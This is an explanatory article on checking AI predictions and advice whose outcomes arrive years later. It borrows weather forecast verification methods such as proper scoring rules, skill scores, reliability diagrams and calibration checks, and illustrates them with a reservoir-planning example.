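# Evaluating AI predictions and advice that can only be checked much later, using methods from weather forecast verification

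## Delayed outcomes and how weather forecasts are checked

Forecast verification measures how good forecasts are by systematically comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884 (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, *Extreme Weather Bench*, 2026). Weather services now apply its methods to models that learned from data to predict the atmosphere. Other artificial intelligence (AI) systems give predictions or advice about events years or decades away. People have to act on these predictions and advice long before the outcomes are known.

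Suppose a regional water authority asks an AI adviser how likely its main reservoir is to fall below the intake pipes within ten years, and the adviser answers 30%. A second reservoir would take eight years to build, so the authority must decide now how far to trust that number. Waiting ten years would give it only one outcome to check, which would be limited evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Suppose another adviser had answered 10%. If the water stays above the pipes, the odds between the two advisers shift only by a ratio of 7 to 9, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 70% and 90%. If it falls below the pipes, the odds shift 3 to 1 toward the adviser that answered 30%, which is useful but far from conclusive.

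### The parts of verification

Verifying a forecast requires a checkable forecast, an observation to compare it with, a known lead time, a score, a reference forecast and a sample of cases. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the international working group JWGFVR, compares a forecast to an experiment, which is not complete until its result is known.

A checkable forecast names an event, a place and a deadline. "The reservoir will come under pressure" names a place at most. Advice is harder to check, because "build a second reservoir" is neither true nor false. Someone first has to extract the predictions behind it, such as a 30% chance of shortage without the new reservoir and 5% with it. Only one of those predictions can be compared with what happens, because the authority will either build the reservoir or not.

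The observation may be a rain gauge reading, a satellite image or an official statistic, and it has errors too. Verifiers mostly ignore these errors, as JWGFVR admits, which is reasonable when they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Evaluators of AI weather models often use a reanalysis instead, which is a best estimate of past states of the atmosphere made by combining observations with a model. ERA5, the usual choice, has known biases, so McGovern and colleagues prefer direct measurements where they exist. A forecast question counts as settled once the outcome is known.

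Lead time is the interval between when a forecast is issued and the time it refers to. Forecasts usually get worse as lead time increases, so a good record at three days is weak evidence of accuracy at three weeks. A score measures how far a forecast was from what was observed. For temperatures, it can simply be the average error in degrees. For probabilities, verifiers favor proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

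A score means little by itself, since some things are easy to predict. Verifiers therefore compare it with the score of a reference forecast, a simple forecast that any serious system ought to beat. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a publication of the US weather agency NOAA, lists the usual choices: climatology (the long-run pattern for the place and season), persistence (no change from the latest observation) or another forecaster's work. The improvement over the reference is called skill. For an error measure E, where lower is better,

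skill = (E of the reference − E of the forecast) / E of the reference.

The choice of reference forecast can greatly change a forecaster's measured skill. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) examined 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City, with lead times of 12 to 24 hours. Human forecasters missed by 2.80°F on average. Persistence missed by 6.62°F, which gives the humans a skill of 58%. But a simple average of two computer-generated forecasts missed by only 3.04°F, and the humans' skill relative to that average is about 8%.

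At longer lead times, comparison with a weak reference can make a sophisticated system look better than it is. Suckling and Smith (2013), in *An Evaluation of Decadal Probability Forecasts from State-of-the-Art Climate Models*, tested four climate models against a much simpler method. To forecast nine years ahead, this method added each of 40 nine-year changes from the historical record to the current global temperature, producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread represents uncertainty. Both the climate models and this "dynamic climatology" beat a fixed climatology, but the dynamic climatology often beat the climate models too. Suckling and Smith expect physical models to do better eventually, as the climate leaves the range of past records, but they saw no proof that the models of the day had done so. For the water authority, the equivalent test would be whether an adviser's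 forecasts improve on one based on how often comparable reservoirs ran low in past ten-year periods.

### What makes a forecast good

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 10% but announces 40% to be safe has issued an inconsistent forecast. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

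A forecast's value can differ from its quality. JWGFVR gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It would do poorly on most standard scores, yet it could greatly help a forecaster write the public bulletin. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality and almost no value. In the reservoir case, if the authority would build at any probability above 20%, confusing 30% with 40% would not affect its decision, but confusing 15% with 25% would, and that could be very expensive.

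Unlike the others, consistency can in principle be checked without an outcome. In practice, outsiders can rarely see a forecaster's private judgment, and Brooks and Doswell left consistency aside for that reason. It is not obvious what the equivalent would be in an AI system. McGovern and colleagues stretch "consistency" to cover whether a weather model performs steadily over time, which is useful to know but is not the property Murphy meant.

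Quality has many sides of its own. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, based its assessment on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, that is, on how often each possible forecast occurred together with each possible outcome. Apart from the order of events in time, everything relevant to quality is in there. The guide from JWGFVR has a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that makes the idea concrete:

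| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The forecasts were right on 304 days, or 83%. That sounds impressive until one notices that a permanent forecast of "no rain" would have been right on 71%. The table holds much more than either percentage, and Murphy and Winkler split it in two ways. Writing f for the forecast and x for the observation,

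p(f, x) = p(x | f) p(f) = p(f | x) p(x).

The middle expression, the calibration–refinement factorization, groups days by what was forecast. It rained 68% of the time after a forecast of rain and 9% of the time after a forecast of no rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs those numbers, along with how often each forecast is made. The expression on the right, the likelihood–base-rate factorization, groups days by whether it rained. The forecaster predicted rain on 78% of the wet days and 15% of the dry ones, in a climate where it rains on 29% of days. Those figures are useful to someone who wants to know whether the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones.

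The drawback is that a joint distribution takes a lot of data to estimate. Brooks and Doswell calculate that comparing two forecasting systems, each with 11 possible forecasts, on a quantity with 11 possible values means estimating 1,330 separate numbers. Their own temperature data at full detail would have required 389,016. They had only 590 days of forecasts, so they had to sort the temperatures into five-degree bins. Evaluating a single adviser that gives probabilities in steps of ten percentage points for yes-or-no events requires only 21 numbers (11 times 2, minus 1), but with ten settled questions there would still be about twice as many numbers to estimate as cases.

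### What delay does

Forecasting systems differ enormously in how fast they supply those cases. The counts below assume one forecast for each period, with no overlaps.

| Forecasts | Outcomes after 1 year | Outcomes after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rain at 100 stations | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| Three-month outlooks for one region | 4 | 40 |
| Ten-year projection of one climate quantity | 0 | 1 |
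| 100 separate ten-year policy questions | 0 | 100 |

According to *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), weather modelers have hundreds of times more test data than climate modelers. Researchers narrow this gap with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past events made using only information from before those events, but the historical record limits how many cases they can test. *Precipitation forecasting utility for proactive agroecosystem management* used seasonal rainfall hindcasts for 1982 to 2024, which supply 43 cases for any given month or season. The study compared 253 models and combinations of models on those 43 years, so some would look good by luck alone. Decadal hindcasts provide even fewer cases. Those used by Suckling and Smith started every five years, so each ten-year forecast overlapped the next by five years.

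Raw counts also overstate the evidence, because outcomes are correlated. One storm wets many stations on the same day, and one recession can settle dozens of policy questions in the same direction. If n outcomes all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 100 policy questions with a correlation of just 0.1, that is about nine, and adding more questions with the same correlation would never raise it above ten. The 100 in the bottom row of the table may therefore provide little more evidence than two years of seasonal outlooks.

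Delay causes two problems, late feedback and few cases, which don't always occur together. A bank that estimates the chance of default on 50,000 ten-year loans waits a long time for the outcomes but gets plenty of cases. Someone who forecasts a US presidential election on the eve of the vote learns the result within days, but the next case is four years away.

When feedback comes late, nobody can correct the system while its advice is still in use. Any supplier also has an incentive to overrate its own forecasts, and the incentive is stronger when disappointing results come too late to have repercussions (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*).

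When there are few cases, even a complete record is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. If events really do have a 30% chance, the share that happens among 1,000 independent ones will nearly always be within three percentage points of 30%. Among ten, anywhere from one to six could happen without being unusual, so it would be hard to tell an excellent adviser from a mediocre one by their records. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, make a related point about climate risks, which are largely one-off and so don't provide a long run of similar bets. They argue that the best available probability may still be too unreliable to act on as a probability, and that an expert who knows this can rationally refuse to bet on it. They suggest asking an easier question, such as whether the chance is below half a percent. The water authority might likewise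 learn more by asking whether the chance of a shortage is clearly below its 20% threshold than by arguing over the exact figure.

Another difficulty is that a forecasting system has usually gone out of service before its forecasts can be checked, and waiting longer only makes this worse. The statistician Leonard Smith bases a general distinction on this problem in *Distinguishing Uncertainty, Diversity and Insight* (2014). In "weather-like" forecasting, a model stays in use much longer than the lead time of its forecasts, and a large archive of forecasts and outcomes exists. The same model is used many times in similar circumstances, and its users can learn from past mistakes (Smith, 2012). In "climate-like" forecasting, the archive is small at best, the model is in use for less than the lead time, and it is doubtful whether past observations are even a relevant starting point. That doubt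 applies to the reference forecast as well as to the system under test.

Smith considers the distinction useful outside the Earth sciences, and a ten-year forecast from an AI adviser seems climate-like in each respect. Developers tend to replace language models within a year or two, so by the time the answer to the reservoir question is known, the system that made the forecast will have been out of use for years. How relevant the result is to the current version will depend on how similar the two systems are. Weather services face a mild form of this problem at every upgrade, and they deal with it by running the new model on past cases.

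### Two kinds of AI system

A machine-learned weather model, also called an emulator, learns from reanalysis data how one state of the atmosphere follows another, instead of solving physical equations. To make a forecast, it typically takes an estimate of the current state, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the process from each new prediction for ten days or more. Bröcker and colleagues recount that from about 2022 several such models reached scores that rival those of the physics-based system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Once trained, they need little computing power to run, which makes very large ensembles possible. Because outcomes arrive daily, this is about as favorable a case for verification as AI offers. But Bröcker and colleagues still urge caution, because evaluations have covered one or a few years at best and some atmospheric processes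 take longer than that.

A language-model forecaster is a system built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its operator supplies a question in ordinary words, often with recent news articles from an automated search, and asks for a probability. Some developers average the answers from several runs. Such a system will give probabilities for questions about coups, drug approvals or reservoir levels, and this breadth makes it attractive as an adviser but awkward to verify. A weather model predicts the same quantities at the same places several times a day, so its sample grows automatically. For a language-model forecaster, somebody has to write each question and settle each answer. Only short-term questions settle soon enough to be useful, and success on those may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

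Weather models lose much of their advantage at longer horizons. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) presents models that were trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate and forecast up to 12 weeks ahead. In one set of examples, the developers compared the forecasts with a simulation they had held back, not with observed weather. For longer horizons still, developers are starting to use AI in climate emulators and in hybrids of learned and physical models. Bröcker and colleagues expect policymakers to rely on these increasingly, at horizons where verification is harder. They leave open how verification methods would need to change and what one should expect of AI forecasts on seasonal and climate scales. One obstacle is that the training data for current AI weather models do not usually include the warming influence of carbon dioxide, which a forecast for the coming decades would need to account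 for. Where test periods are too short, Bröcker and colleagues suggest looking further back into the past or generating synthetic data, though they caution that synthetic data may no longer have the statistical properties of real weather.

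## Scoring rules for probability forecasts

Forecasters who know which scoring rule an evaluator will use can adjust their forecasts to it, and developers can train a model to score well on it. A badly chosen rule can therefore make forecasts worse as well as misrank them.

### Three common scores

The best-known score for yes-or-no events is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let pᵢ be the forecast probability in case i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over n cases,

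Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. The adviser who gave a 30% chance of the reservoir falling below its intake pipes would score 0.09 if the water stayed above them and 0.49 if it fell below. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some authors add the squared error for the opposite event, which doubles every value.

The logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

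log score = −(1/n) Σ [xᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

With this sign, a lower score is again better. The adviser would score 0.36 if the water stayed above the pipes and 1.20 if it fell below them.

For a quantity such as temperature, a probability forecast is a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and let y be the observed value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

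CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it be at most z?"

The expression on the right is easier to use with an ensemble. Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22°C, and the temperature turns out to be 21°C. The members miss by 1.67 degrees on average, and two random draws from the ensemble differ by 1.78 degrees on average. The CRPS is 1.67 minus half of 1.78, or 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 20°C would score 1 degree, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this lets us compare single-number forecasts directly with probabilistic ones.

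### Why honesty pays under a proper score

A proper score, which on average rewards honest reports best, is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q.

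Absolute error, |p − x|, can reward forecasters for exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected error of forecasting p is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a forecaster who believes 70%, this is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when the forecast is 100%.

| Report by a forecaster who believes 70% | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
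| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error, then, the forecaster should claim to be certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best report is either 0% or 100% for any belief other than exactly 50%.

The percentage of correct calls has a milder fault. If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to be right 70% of the time whether they report 51% or 99%. They lose nothing by reporting 70%, but they have no incentive to do so. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies of language-model forecasters that report this measure, and recommends keeping it only as a sanity check.

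A proper score can stop being proper when an evaluator converts it into a skill score. If the reference forecast is the event's frequency in the cases being evaluated, the skill formula divides the forecaster's errors by a number that depends on the outcomes. For uncommon events, that number is smallest when few of them happen, so errors count most in those samples and forecasters gain by giving probabilities lower than they believe. The gain shrinks as cases accumulate, but ten-year forecasts may never provide enough cases to make it negligible. Taking the reference frequency from earlier data avoids the problem.

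### How the Brier and log scores treat a bad miss

The two scores differ most when a forecaster calls something nearly impossible and it happens.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, lowering its forecast probability from 1% to 0.1% would have added less than 0.02 to the Brier score but 2.3 to the log score (using natural logarithms). Each further tenfold cut in the probability would have added another 2.3 to the log score.

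Both scores are proper, so propriety can't settle which treatment is better. It guarantees that the true probability does best on average, but it doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. Suppose a type of flood has a 5% chance each year. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 11%. By the formula above, their expected Brier scores exceed the best possible one by 0.0025 and 0.0036, so the forecaster who always says 0% does better on average. Under the log score, the first flood gives that forecaster an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. *The problem with the Brier score* uses a comparison of this kind to argue that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts when events are rare.

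If the true probability is p and the forecast is off by d, the expected Brier score gets worse by d², whatever p is. For small d, the expected log score gets worse by about d²/(2p(1 − p)), following the derivation in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). A small error of a given size therefore worsens the expected log score about 25 times as much when p is near 1% as when it is near 50%.

The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. If the true chance is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% have the same expected Brier score, but the 60% forecast has the better expected log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the true chance by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favors the one closer to 50%.

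That severity has drawbacks. One confident miss can outweigh years of good forecasts, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that people who lose huge numbers of points this way may overreact. Mistakes in recording outcomes also matter more. A proper score rewards forecasters for giving the probability of the *recorded* outcome, and if 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, even an impossible event has a 2% chance of counting as a "yes." Paleka and colleagues consider a case where true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 2% of outcomes recorded wrongly, a forecaster who otherwise reports true probabilities can improve the log score by never going below about 4% or above 96%. Such an error rate is realistic, since they cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions settled by an AI search tool.

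Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends matching the penalty to the task. For advice about unlikely disasters, the log score seems the better match if someone checks the recorded outcomes carefully. If only a few questions have been settled, however, a single surprise may decide the ranking, so it makes sense to report both scores.

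The mix of questions also affects the average score. Always forecasting the correct long-run frequency b earns an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips but only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no skill on the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another forecaster has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score, although a water authority or a disaster agency might much prefer the first.

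### What a single-number forecast aims at

Many systems give one number instead of a distribution, and different numbers can honestly summarize the same belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow, a 25% chance of 10 mm and a 15% chance of 40 mm. The mean of that distribution is 8.5 mm, the median is 0 mm and the 90% quantile (the lowest amount with at least a 90% chance of not being exceeded) is 40 mm.

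The scoring function determines whether a forecaster should report the mean, the median or another quantile. Expected squared error equals the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so the mean minimizes it. Under absolute error, raising the forecast slightly helps if the outcome lies above it and hurts if the outcome lies below it. These are equally likely at the median, so the median minimizes expected absolute error. To target the 90% quantile, an evaluator can penalize each millimeter of underforecasting nine times as heavily as each millimeter of overforecasting. Absolute error fails for probabilities because it favors the median. If an event coded 0 or 1 has a 70% chance, its median is 1, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting 100% instead of 70%.

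In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show how badly a mismatch can mislead. A "statistician" knew how the computer generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
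|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician, the only one of the three with any knowledge, lost to the pessimist on absolute error and to the optimist on relative error. Most daily values fell well below the mean, so the mean was the wrong forecast under either measure. If the statistician had known the scoring function in advance, they could have reported the median and cut the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the scoring function beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the distribution. If an AI adviser projects "a 12% fall in inflow" without saying whether that is a mean, a median or a cautious lower bound, it may be too late to ask once the outcome is known.

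### Why squared error blurs weather maps

Meteorologists have long favored squared error. Gneiting found 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarized forecast performance with an average score, and 58 of them used squared error. Developers of machine-learned weather models also commonly train them on it, so the models learn to forecast something close to the mean.

That becomes a problem when the position of a storm is uncertain. Suppose a storm will hit one of four equally likely towns, with winds there 20 m/s above normal. The best map under squared error shows no storm at all, only slightly stronger wind everywhere:

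| Forecast | Expected sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Full storm at one of the towns | 600 |
| No storm anywhere | 400 |
| 5 m/s above normal at all four towns | 300 |

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong town is penalized twice, once for predicting a storm where none occurred and once for missing the storm that occurred elsewhere. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. In this case, it makes a realistic forecast score worse than one with no storm.

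Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general argument. Let the observed quantity have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with what happens. The expected squared error is then

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast shows only half the natural variability and has an error of 0.75. A forecast with realistic variability has an error of 1, no better than always predicting the average.

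The same argument applies separately to large and small weather patterns. Small patterns are harder to predict, especially at long lead times, so training on squared error flattens them most. In GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, patterns smaller than about 1,250 km had lost over a quarter of their natural variance by day five. Subich and colleagues retrained the model with a modified error measure that penalizes wrong variability separately from poor correlation, so flattening unpredictable patterns no longer improves its score. After retraining, variability stayed realistic for patterns as small as about 160 km.

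Tests on storms from 2022 support the diagnosis. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, both versions located storms equally well, and the retrained one largely removed the extra weakness in the original's storms. The original could evidently locate storms well enough, but training on that score had led it to underestimate their strength.

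Averaging is harmless for a yes-or-no question, because the mean of an outcome coded 1 for yes and 0 for no is the probability of a yes. A language-model forecaster trained on squared error therefore learns to give probabilities, which is what its users want. An average is misleading when someone reads it as a description of what will happen.

### Comparing models that aim at different things

Physics-based models are designed to produce a plausible state of the atmosphere, with storms at full strength. Squared error favors models trained to minimize it over physics-based ones, and switching to another error measure only changes which type of model has the advantage.

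Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, get around this by converting each model's output to probabilities first. They take a model's past forecasts together with the outcomes and find the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS. The one constraint is that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. They call that lowest average the potential CRPS. It depends only on how a model orders the cases, so it is the same whether the model reports means, medians or high quantiles. A simulation with 10,000 cases confirms this:

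| Forecast reports the | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** | 3.52 |

Each forecast wins on the measure that matches its target, although all three contain the same information.

Gneiting and colleagues then applied the method to 2020 forecasts of surface pressure, temperature and wind. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts at every lead time tested, from one to ten days, when both started from the same estimate of current conditions. Its advantage therefore can't come just from training on the error measure used to evaluate it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends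 the approach with a score that puts more weight on extremes.

A model that is always five degrees too warm gets the same potential CRPS as it would without that bias, because the conversion removes it. That suits a weather service that corrects raw output before publishing it, but not someone who acts on the raw number. The method also needs many cases. The 2020 comparison had about 730 at each location. With only two cases, any model that puts them in the right order gets a perfect score, and a random guess would do that half the time. Long-range advice will rarely supply enough outcomes, so it is better to ask the adviser for probabilities from the start.

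### Training on the score used for evaluation

Verifiers traditionally used scores to evaluate finished forecasts, but developers of machine learning models now also use them to shape the models. More than 200 experts discussed the consequences at a workshop in October 2025. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), a summary from the World Meteorological Organization, reports that some scores can make forecasts too smooth and others can lead models to predict too much rain.

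Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same score, and whether using different scores would be better or would put the model at an unfair disadvantage. Even when the scores are the same, a good result on new test cases is evidence that the model does well on that score. It is much weaker evidence about anything the score neglects, such as the strength of storms in GraphCast's case.

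For probability forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues consider the matter much less serious, because every strictly proper score has the same optimum. But real systems fall short of that optimum, and the flood example shows that two proper scores can then rank them differently. Training on a single score could also leave errors that the score barely penalizes. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.01%, a language model that forecasts 1% loses only about 0.0001 in expected Brier score, so training on that score does little to correct the error. Evaluators can guard against this by also reporting a score that the developers didn't train on.

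### When only first place counts

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts on the assumption that forecasters want the best expected score. A prize for first place gives them a reason to try to rank first instead, and so does a buyer who picks the top system on a leaderboard.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster in September 2024 who faces questions about US politics and economics in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both winners and averages the two, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that win were certain.

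In their coin-flip model of the same situation, the election is a toss-up and there are 100 questions. Each question has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if the Republican wins and a one-third chance if the Democrat wins, and the answers are independent given the winner. The honest answer to every question is 50%. A gambler who bets on the Republican answers 67% to every question, and one who bets on the Democrat answers 33%.

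| Forecaster | Expected Brier score if the Republican wins | Expected Brier score if the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Republican (67%) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Honest (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Bets on the Democrat (33%) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes first in only about 4% of such contests. In the rest, the gambler who guessed the election right wins. The log score gives the same ranking. Adding more questions would further reduce the honest forecaster's chance of a lucky win, because they would all depend on the same election. If a buyer hires the winner and the next set of questions depends on a new toss-up, the expected score is 0.278 if the system gambles again, compared with 0.250 for the honest forecaster.

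The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest reported using such tactics deliberately, structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether language-model forecasters do anything similar, since the models' answers are not very consistent with one another. Even without any intent, if developers enter many systems with different political or economic biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will tend to score best, and its score will overstate its ability.

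Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods, so that the 2024 election is unknown in only one test. For ten-year forecasts, this would take decades. Without waiting that long, a sponsor can remove the incentive to gamble by paying forecasters according to their scores instead of their ranks. The buyer still has to allow for luck, because a single event may have decided most of the outcomes behind the ranking.

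## Checking whether stated probabilities match frequencies

The Brier score combines all the errors in a set of forecasts into a single number. Someone acting on a forecast may only want to know whether to take its probability at face value. If an adviser gives each of many reservoirs a 30% chance of running low, about 30% of them should run low. A forecaster is calibrated if this holds for every probability they use.

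### Reading a reliability diagram

Verifiers check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group past forecasts with similar probabilities, calculate how often the event happened in each group, and plot that frequency against the group's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal, where forecast and frequency are equal. A small histogram underneath usually shows how often the forecaster used each probability, because a point based on four cases is less reliable than one based on four hundred.

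| Shape of the curve | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Below the diagonal throughout | Events happen less often than forecast |
| Above the diagonal throughout | Events happen more often than forecast |
| Flatter than the diagonal | Overconfidence: low probabilities are too low and high ones too high |
| Steeper than the diagonal | Underconfidence: probabilities stay too close to the middle |
| Horizontal | Events are equally frequent whatever the forecast |

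Suppose a forecaster says 20% a hundred times and the event happens 30 times, then says 80% a hundred times and the event happens 70 times. The diagram has one point above the diagonal on the left and one below it on the right, so the forecaster is overconfident.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the points on such a diagram determine the Brier score. Let nₖ of the n forecasts have the value pₖ, let oₖ be the fraction of those cases in which the event happened, and let o be the fraction over all n cases. By the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, the average squared error in group k is

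(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The last term is the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over the groups, it equals the total variance, o(1 − o), minus the variance between groups. Therefore

Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term, reliability, measures how far the points lie from the diagonal, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how much the frequencies differ from group to group, and a high value is good. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events and is largest when they happen half the time.

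In the example, each group's forecast is 0.1 from its frequency and each frequency is 0.2 from the overall 0.5. The score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Other forecasters facing events that happen half the time might do as follows:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% and 80%; frequencies are 30% and 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
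| Says 30% and 70%; frequencies match | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Says 33% and 67%; frequencies match | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first and third forecasters get the same score for different reasons. One separates likely from unlikely events better but gives probabilities that are too extreme, while the other is calibrated but knows less. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) warns that language models can also get similar scores for different reasons. A model with little knowledge that makes cautious forecasts can score about as well as one that makes confident forecasts from faulty recall of past events.

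Calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. If 15% of comparable reservoirs run low within ten years, an adviser who gives every reservoir a 15% chance of running low is calibrated but can't tell the water authority which ones need attention. Statisticians therefore look for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Sharp forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 100%, or narrow ranges for a quantity. Anyone can state extreme probabilities or narrow ranges, so sharpness counts only if the forecasts are calibrated.

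### Calibration for numerical quantities

For an ensemble forecast of a quantity such as river flow, verifiers look at where the observation falls among the members. In the earlier example, with members at 18, 20 and 22°C, the observed 21°C is in the third of four possible positions. If the observation behaves like another draw from the distribution that produced the members, each position is equally likely, so a histogram of the positions over many cases, called a rank histogram, should be flat.

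A forecast that gives a full distribution F allows a finer check of calibration. If y is the observed value, F(y) is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than y. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform (PIT). For a calibrated forecaster, a tenth of the PIT values fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The table shows how various faults in bell-shaped forecasts change this pattern.

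| Forecast distribution | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half as wide as it should be | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Dome |
| Right width, but one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | Sloping up to the right |

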